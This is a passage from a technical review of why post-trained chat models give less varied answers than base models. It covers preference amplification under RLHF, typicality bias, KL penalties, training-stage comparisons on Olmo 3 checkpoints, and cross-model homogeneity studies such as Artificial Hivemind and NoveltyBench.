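A better measure is how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, divided by the rate for people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) applied it to four small chat models in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. On survey questions, three of the four models gave matching answers more often than people did, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On coding tasks, where the researchers scored how similar the programs were, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied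 than people. These were finished chat models, so the figures don't show which training stage was responsible. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that supervised fine-tuning on limited data can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, so the reference model may or may not be uneven before preference training starts.

### Typicality bias

Amplification needs a reward difference, and many requests have answers that seem equally good. *Verbalized Sampling*, an ICML 2026 paper named after the prompting method it proposes, offers a reason why rewards would differ anyway. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers. The researchers measure how conventional an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, and write the reward as

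$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so has no effect on the result.) Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

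With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 5. If two jokes are equally good and the reference model produces them 60% and 40% of the time, the trained model will produce them about 88% and 12% of the time. A slight preference among raters for the more familiar joke is enough to cause this, even if they don't agree on which joke is funnier.

The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters score both the correctness and the overall helpfulness of each answer. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the more typical answer, meaning the one with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model, got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was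 one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness score. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

These estimates don't fit directly into the formula, because the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token but derived $\gamma$ from the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers that are all $L$ tokens long, the average is the total divided by $L$, so the exponent becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta L)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ this gives:

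| Length of answers | Exponent at β = 0.1 | Exponent at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.3 |

If raters respond to average typicality, the bias could make a model name the same city almost every time, but would have much less effect on the exact wording of a 200-token story. It could still favour one kind of story over another if one is more predictable per token.

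The estimated preference for typical answers may also include some preference for better ones. The main comparison matched pairs only on correctness, and a base model usually gives clear, coherent text a higher probability than clumsy text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. The second finding suggests that a single linear term for typicality is too simple.

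*Verbalized Sampling* also measures how often five base models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Across four preference datasets, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. The paper's text puts them 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest rate in its chart is 1.6 points above. The labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so the tendency isn't specific to human raters. This test doesn't control for correctness.

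### Does the KL penalty cause the narrowing?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as opposing collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

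The formula for the optimal policy supports the second view. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues' results for ordinary RLHF on Llama-2-7B are consistent with this, as output entropy rose from 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1.05 at $\beta = 1$. The increase was small, and the answers also became shorter.

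The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows only that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. With an 80/20 preference and $\beta = 0.1$, the less popular answer has about one chance in a million, so a user who asks the same question ten times will almost certainly not see it.

Slocum and colleagues have a more specific complaint, which survives this objection. The KL penalty has two parts:

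$$-\beta\,\text{KL} = \beta \times \text{entropy of } \pi \; + \; \beta \times \text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards text that is probable under the reference model. Because both have the same weight, a developer who wants more variety must also hold the model closer to the reference. Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights. The second part has the same form as typicality bias, so together they give typical text a weight of $\alpha + \beta$, while entropy has a weight of $\beta$. The exponent $\gamma$ is the ratio $(\alpha + \beta)/\beta$.

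Another dispute is about the direction of the penalty, which matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. Standard RLHF uses reverse KL, whereas forward KL averages $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi$ over the reference model's answers. Lambert's textbook gives the common intuition that reverse KL tends to encourage "mode seeking", in which a model can settle on one peak of the target distribution, while forward KL encourages it to cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that reverse KL causes mode collapse and forward KL would be the ideal remedy.

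GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, where minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so minimising either divergence can reproduce the target. With a reverse KL penalty, the target is $\pi^*$. Under common settings, $\pi^*$ has most of its probability on one answer, so a model that collapses onto that answer has optimised its objective correctly.

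A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimal policy:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their original ratio. Maximising reward with this penalty also isn't the same as minimising forward KL to some fixed target, so there is no reason to expect the model to cover every peak.

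The direction of the KL penalty still affects how fast the less popular answer disappears as $\beta$ falls. In the 60/40 example with $\beta = 0.1$, forward KL gives about 89/11 and reverse KL gives 98/2. At $\beta = 0.01$, forward KL gives about 99/1, whereas reverse KL leaves B with a probability of roughly 1 in $4 \times 10^{17}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that reverse KL isn't the root cause of the narrowing, but switching to forward KL can make it less severe.

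Their title also overstates their result, because both penalties can produce a policy with several peaks if the rewards, the reference probabilities and $\beta$ happen to balance. They propose adjusting the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

### Collapse when the rewards are equal

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows narrowing that the optimal policy can't fully explain. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both the same reward. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. That initial bias could explain a large majority of 1s, but not the runs that ended with only 2s.

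A toy calculation shows how training can miss the optimum. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and starts with a probability of 0.4 for "1", 0.2 for "2" and 0.4 for badly formatted replies. Valid answers earn a reward of 1 and badly formatted ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each valid answer is 0.4 above average. Gradient ascent raises an answer's score in proportion to its probability times this advantage, which is 0.16 for "1" and 0.08 for "2". As a result, "1" becomes more likely relative to "2", although both earn the same reward.

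The KL penalty should eventually restore the original ratio, but it is weak at the values of $\beta$ in the experiment, which went as low as 0.001. Training also estimates the penalty from the model's own samples, so once these contain almost no 2s, the penalty can do little to correct the balance. Chance differences early in training could explain why some runs went the other way.

The effect was much weaker on open-ended requests. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model and two standard algorithms, the average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, changes within the margin of error. A diversity score based on text embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, but the variety of word sequences rose.

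### Across prompts and across companies

The optimal-policy formula applies to one prompt at a time, so each argument needs further assumptions to predict the other kinds of sameness.

| Source of narrowing | Repeated answers to one prompt | Answers to different prompts | Different companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority amplification | Narrower wherever raters lean one way | More alike if raters favour the same features everywhere | More alike if their raters lean the same way |
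| Uneven reference model | Narrow if the reference was narrow | Alike if the reference had fixed habits | Alike if the reference models had the same habits |
| Typicality bias | Narrower, even among equally good answers | More alike if the same phrases are typical for many prompts | More alike if their base models favour the same answers |
| Training that misses the optimum | Narrower, partly by chance | No clear prediction | Less alike if chance favours different answers |

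Majority amplification makes the clearest prediction about answers to different prompts. If 55% of raters prefer an answer with a bulleted list, whatever the question, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise a model's use of lists from 50% of answers to 88%, on cooking and tax law alike. Raters do have preferences of this kind. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that they are slightly more likely to choose longer answers, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard RLHF inadvertently magnifies subtle patterns in preference data. Habits learned on some prompts can also spread to others because the same parameters answer every prompt, which the formula doesn't account for.

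Typicality bias can make different companies' models more or less alike, depending on whether their base models favor the same answer. Suppose company A's base model tells the first of two jokes 60% of the time and company B's tells it 55% of the time. The two models tell the same joke in 51% of trials. If typicality bias raises both distributions to the fifth power and renormalizes them, agreement rises to 68%. But if company B's base model instead tells the second joke 55% of the time, the same change lowers agreement from 49% to 32%.

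Base models train on much of the same web text, so they probably share some favourite answers. In the agreement test, all five base models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, tended to assign higher probability to the answers that raters preferred, but this doesn't show that they share a favourite answer. Developers who train on the same public preference data would also give their models a common source of leanings, whether the labels came from people or from GPT-4.

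Character names in fiction are a counterexample. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work which found that Google's Gemma models overuse the name Elara, whereas other models favour Elias. Each model can therefore give a narrow range of answers that differs from the range other models give.

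## The same model before and after each training stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of one model at successive training stages.

Each version started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and was trained to summarise Reddit posts. One had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 120,000 posts with summaries. Another then went through RLHF, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. In a third version, best-of-16, the fine-tuned model wrote 16 summaries and the same reward model picked one, with no further training.

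Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, correcting for length, and measured the average distance between text embeddings. They also used a classifier that judges whether sentences from two answers contradict or imply each other. They computed each score over the 16 summaries of one post, then over one summary from each of 500 different posts.

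RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than the supervised model's in both wording and embedding distance. Summaries of different posts were also less varied after RLHF, but the difference was much smaller. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully in either case, which is unsurprising for summaries of the same text. The pattern was the same in OPT, another model family, at several sizes.

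Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied as the supervised model's, and GPT-4 rated them above the RLHF summaries. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss of variety across posts. But best-of-16 optimises much more weakly than RLHF. It can make an answer at most 16 times as probable, whereas the optimal RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the odds of an answer by about 485 million for every extra point of reward. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the method of optimisation or the amount of it causes the loss.

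In theory, a larger KL penalty should preserve variety by keeping the model closer to the more varied supervised model. In the experiments, however, raising the penalty lowered both the quality of the outputs and the variety among outputs for the same post. This trend must reverse at some point, because a large enough penalty would leave the supervised model almost unchanged. Training probably stopped short of the optimum at the penalty values tested.

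The evidence is weaker for general instructions. Initial experiments with models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, showed no meaningful difference in diversity between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures work best on answers of about a sentence and are affected by the greater length of RLHF answers. The supervised model's answers may also have lacked variety before RLHF began, because it had learned from the answers of a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

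### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues' diversity comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, so it cannot show how much diversity is lost during supervised fine-tuning. Other researchers have attributed the loss to different stages depending on the task. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that supervised and reward-based steps differ in how they affect two kinds of diversity: how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token, and how much its complete answers differ. The first can be high while the second is low, for example when a model gives "big" and "large" similar probabilities in every sentence but tells the same story each time.

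*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the stages in the most detail. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer released a checkpoint after every stage, along with the training data. All 13 models in the study have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model.

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. Their fine-tuning used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and their DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

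Reinforcement learning for the Think and Instruct models rewards answers that a program can check and uses no KL penalty. DPO is therefore the stage closest to RLHF, although the developers built its preference pairs using an automatic method and GPT as a judge.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and removed the written reasoning before scoring them. The table shows how average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

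| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct row omits a step, because Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint rather than the base model. Variety fell from 100 to 38 with the first round of fine-tuning, rose to 62 with the second, and then fell to 39 and finally 34. Supervised fine-tuning thus caused both the largest loss in the study and the largest recovery.

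The averages also cover very different tasks. For the Instruct models, the scores on individual tasks give these changes, again as percentages of the base model's diversity and rounded:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −47 | −16 | −2 | 35 |
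| Real user requests (WildBench) | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |

DPO removed the most points on summaries, the kind of task where Kirk and colleagues had found the clearest effect of RLHF. On the four open-ended tasks at the top, where sameness matters most, DPO removed between 2 and 16 points, while supervised fine-tuning removed between 47 and 65.

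Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced variety so little in the Think models because their answers were already alike. When a model's answers are alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair are both close to what it would write anyway, so the loss changes the model little. DPO can remove more variety from a model whose answers still differ.

The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. It fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models, and on stories from 6.9 to 2.6. Variety of wording, however, often increased. On stories, the length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would therefore suggest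 that post-training made the stories more varied.

The sampling temperature may exaggerate some of the differences. The researchers used 0.6 for every model, which makes likely answers even more likely. It turns a 90/10 split into about 97.5/2.5, so a narrow model looks narrower than it would at temperature 1, the setting Kirk and colleagues used.

The RL-Zero row is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had hardly improved, and training that barely changes a model will also preserve it. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered correctly on the first attempt 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A GPT judge showed no clear preference between their stories and the base model's.

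One exception is a coding version that the developers trained for longer. Its success rate on the programming test HumanEval was 66.5%, up from 1.6% for the base model. The average distance between its working programs was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model, though the base model produced few working programs to compare.

### Fine-tuning copies the variety of its data

The difference between the Think and Instruct models suggests, as Karouzos and colleagues conclude, that the breadth of the fine-tuning data matters more than the method. They advise against using one or two teacher models when variety is important. Their comparison alone cannot establish this conclusion, because the two lines differ in their starting point and the presence of written reasoning as well as in the number of sources.

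Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the proportions in its examples. If 60% of the example answers to a prompt are A and 40% are B, the model that best fits the data answers A 60% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning therefore makes a model's answers narrow when the examples are narrow, and can make them more varied when the examples are varied. Preference training would amplify the same split among raters, so the model would answer A more than 60% of the time.

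Skobelev and colleagues observed this copying when they fine-tuned their four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. With enough examples, two answers from any one of the models matched about as often as two people's answers did.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the number of teachers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on a fixed number of worked solutions, from either one teacher model or twelve, before reinforcement learning. With twelve teachers, the model solved more puzzles in 64 attempts. Choosing solutions that used different approaches also helped when they all came from one teacher. Repeated attempts only help a model that tries different things, though this test doesn't measure how alike the answers are.

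Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's opinions without any preference training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group. They trained separate copies of a model towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models in the study, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

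Every method made the trained side dominate when the prompt expressed no preference. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose it on nearly all the test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and to answers in the model's own words, although training had used only multiple choice. (How well such models can still adopt the other view when asked is a separate matter.)

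This experiment deliberately used a one-sided training signal. Its results show how readily each method turns such a signal into a general tendency, but not how one-sided ordinary post-training data are.

### The chat format

Chat models receive each message inside a template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Base models are not trained on such templates, so comparing a base model with a chat model often means changing the prompt format as well as the weights.

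*The Price of Format* (2025) tests the effect of format separately by giving a model the same requests in a full chat template and with a simpler steering prompt. Answers were less varied in the template. The model's parameters are identical in both conditions, so it must still be able to produce some of the missing answers. The template's markers probably trigger assistant-style answers because they appeared beside such answers throughout post-training.

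The template cannot explain differences between two fine-tuned checkpoints that receive the same prompt, such as Kirk and colleagues' summarisers. The template comparison also covers only two styles of prompt, so it doesn't show how much variety a base model's format would restore.

Karouzos and colleagues tested another part of the format, the Think models' written reasoning, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. Variety hardly changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on HumanEval. They conclude that removing the reasoning doesn't restore variety on any task, and that the narrowing lies in the model's weights.

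Their scores contradict this for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with the base model's 0.279. The Reddit summaries also got worse, and their win rate against reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%. So the reasoning did suppress variety on these tasks, though much of the variety regained without it may have come from poor summaries.

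### Lost answers and lost errors

A base model's varied output includes wrong answers, unfinished sentences and replies to a different question. Removing these makes the answers more alike, but no user would want them back. Karouzos and colleagues cite *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) for the view that the apparent loss of diversity is quality control.

They tested this view on tasks with answers that a program can check. For each model, they computed embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, about 70% of the drop over all answers.

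The share of the drop that remained among correct answers varied widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues report 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, the share was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Almost all of the base model's HumanEval programs were broken, so nearly all of their variety was among incorrect answers.

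These shares may understate the narrowing. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice, and a weak base model does that mostly on easy problems, where correct answers tend to resemble each other. The comparison also requires a clear standard of correctness, which stories and advice don't have. The GPT judge preferred the final Instruct model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so the base model's extra variety came with worse writing. That figure doesn't show how varied the base model's good stories were.

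*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts diversity only among answers of adequate quality, and by that measure preference-tuned models are more diverse than base models. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which three are good, each with a different plot. A chat model writes 15 good stories with five plots between them. The chat model produces more distinct good stories, five instead of three, even though any two of its good stories are more likely to share a plot.

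The first count matters to someone who reads 16 drafts and keeps the best, while the similarity of two good answers matters more when thousands of people each ask once and use the answer they get. Preference training can improve the first count and also make good answers more similar, so the studies don't contradict each other.

Chat answers to contested questions can also become alike because each one presents both sides. Ten base-model answers differ a good deal if five argue for a policy and five argue against it. Ten chat answers that each present both sides are nearly identical, although each reader sees more of the debate. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* accounts for this by classifying an answer's stance as yes, no, both or other. An embedding score doesn't record stance, so a low score on PRISM could come from a model that always takes one side or from one that always gives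 both.

This possibility weakens the case that the loss on contested values is a loss of viewpoints. It doesn't apply to a story or a joke, since a single story cannot contain the plots of the stories the model no longer writes.

### Variation within people and between them

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which requires a simulated population of individuals who think differently. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether models produce such a population or many copies of one individual who answers at random.

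Suppose we ask 100 people in each of two towns to name the colour they associate with "chalk", and then ask them again. In the first town, half the people say white both times and the other half say blue both times. In the second, everyone tosses a coin each time to choose between white and blue. About half the answers in each town are white and half are blue, so any measure of the pooled answers gives both towns about the same score, even though only the first town has people with different associations.

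Coding white as 0 and blue as 1 makes the difference exact:

$$\text{variance of all answers} = \text{average variance within a person} + \text{variance between people's averages}$$

The total is 0.25 in both towns, but it comes entirely from differences between people in the first and entirely from variation within each person in the second. Raising a model's sampling temperature adds randomness to every simulated person, so it can increase the total without creating any differences between them.

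Murthy and colleagues compared ten open models with existing data from people. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (2025), their shorter account of the work, describes two tasks. In the first, people chose which of 88 colours best matched a word. They did this twice for each word, so the researchers could separate variation within one person's answers from variation between people. In the second, people judged similarity, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many different concepts the population held. This task also covered American politicians, about whom people differ more than they do about animals.

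To simulate different individuals, the researchers varied the temperature or put different text before the question, such as a description of a person. Unrelated and randomly shuffled text increased diversity more than the personal descriptions. No model came near the human score of 15.82 on the colour task, and only a few models without preference training reached the human level on the similarity task.

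Models with preference training, from human or AI feedback, were generally no more diverse than their counterparts without it. Google's Gemma models were an exception on the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Nearly every model, with or without preference training, was less diverse than people, which suggests that most of this deficit has some other cause. A single model may be a poor substitute for a group of different people, however varied its answers are.

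### The share that belongs to preference training

DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points of variety that the Instruct models lost relative to the base model, or about a third, and for 4 of the 62 points that the Think models lost. On the four open-ended tasks, DPO's share of the Instruct models' total loss ranges from 3% on real user requests to 24% on general instructions.

These shares depend on the order of the stages. DPO removed 37% of the variety remaining in the Instruct models and 11% of that remaining in the Think models, so it might have removed far more from a model that had not already lost most of its variety in fine-tuning. RLHF with human comparisons can also cause a substantial loss, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' summarisers after supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries.

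The training stages are also less separate than they appear in the tables. GPT-4 and the other teacher models had already been through post-training, which for GPT-4 included preference training. A model that learns to copy such a teacher's answers can inherit the effects of preference training during its own supervised stage. Some of the 62 points that Think lost in fine-tuning may therefore come from a teacher's preference training, but we can't tell how much from the Olmo checkpoints.

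RLHF is only one contributor to the repetitiveness of chat models. On open-ended requests to Olmo 3, most of the measured narrowing of answers occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made it worse. It is unknown whether the same split holds for the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the checkpoints between training stages.

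## How similar the answers of deployed chat models are

Researchers without access to the training checkpoints can still put the same question to many finished chat models and compare the answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*.

The Infinity-Chat dataset contains 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected them from short English requests to GPT-4, keeping those with many acceptable answers. More than half ask for creative content, and 15.2% ask for ideas.

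### Fifty answers to each query

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues used 100 queries that people had confirmed to be open-ended, and each model answered each query 50 times. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and top-p was 0.9, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Top-p sampling makes the answers slightly more alike because it drops rare continuations.

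When each of the 25 models with detailed results answered the same query repeatedly, the average embedding similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Sampling at temperature 2.0 while excluding very unlikely tokens reduced the share of cases above 0.8 to 61.2%.

Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases.

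In this study, answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different models. The within-model average is roughly 0.86, if each case lies in the middle of its reported range, while no pair of different models in the main comparison exceeds 0.82. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) incorrectly describes the agreement between models as even stronger than the repetition within one model.

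Another of the study's measures supports this. For each query, the researchers took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The count would be 1 if every model had its own distinctive answer, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on the model. The average was about 8, so the models overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

### One metaphor, and what a score of 0.8 means

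The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". When Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, labelled both the original answers and new ones by what they compare time to. They found one dominant comparison and a long tail of others, rather than two clusters. A two-dimensional plot can hide such a tail, because it discards most of the differences between embeddings. Time was also one of the least varied topics they tried, so the example makes the models look more uniform than they usually are.

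Their second objection concerns the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so they will score higher than answers to unrelated questions even if they share no ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. They conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains under the stricter comparison.

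People's judgements also differ from embedding scores. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had three raters judge each of 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Across all pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the raters' scores for similarity of meaning. Using the same embedding model to match answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.61. The correlation with similarity of form, such as length and use of lists, was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

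### Whether automatic scorers treat good answers equally

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements: 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and 12,500 comparisons between two answers to the same query. Each answer or pair had 25 raters, who often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

The researchers compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score: ratings from six reward models, ratings from four language-model judges, and scores from 56 language models based on the probability each model assigned to the answer. All three matched the human ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally, and also for those on which the raters disagreed most.

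This could help explain the narrow range of answers, because RLHF amplifies any gap in reward, even between answers that people like equally. But some of the drop in agreement would occur with any imperfect scorer. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings over all answers. In a subset with half the spread in human ratings, the correlation falls to 0.35 if the reward model's errors stay the same size. It falls because the answers differ less in quality, even though the reward model is just as accurate. A more direct test would measure the gap in reward between answers that people rate equally.

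### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead of averaging similarities. It treats two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as a new answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on them. On 100 test pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

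They gave 1,100 prompts to 20 chat models and sampled ten answers per prompt from each model at temperature 1. They also calculated a utility score out of 10, which gives credit only for new answers and weights them by quality. Later answers count for less, since a user may stop asking before reaching them. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
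| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

Smaller models generally gave more distinct answers, although the largest Llama model was more varied than the 70B one. The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers but one of the lower utility scores in the table, so much of its variety was of little use. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models, so its variety did not come only from bad answers.

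Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts and gave more distinct answers than most of the models. When asked for a Fields Medal winner, the eight people named seven different mathematicians. In five sample answers, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. For the best car to buy in 2023, the people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. GPT-4o also rolled an imaginary 20-sided die five times and got 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would all land from 13 to 17 about once in a thousand attempts.

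All eight people worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers. But the test compares eight people with repeated samples from one model, and any one of those people would probably recommend the same car if asked again. The test therefore does not show that a model is more repetitive than an individual, though the comparison is fair for a service that millions of people use instead of asking one another.

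Comparing one answer from each of many models with one answer from each of many people avoids this problem. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

### Positive reviews and reassuring advice

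A model can also respond the same way to prompts that call for different responses. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared a model's output with the kind of human writing it probably learned from. They define generative monoculture as occurring when the model's texts vary less than the human ones in some attribute, such as sentiment.

One test compared human and model reviews of 742 books, using ten human reviews of each book from Goodreads and reviews by five models. Average sentiment for a book ranged from 0 to 1 in the human reviews. In Llama-2-chat's reviews it was above 0.85 for most books, so the model was positive about books that many readers disliked. If a positive review counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, an average above 0.85 means that at most one in ten of the model's reviews of a book was negative.

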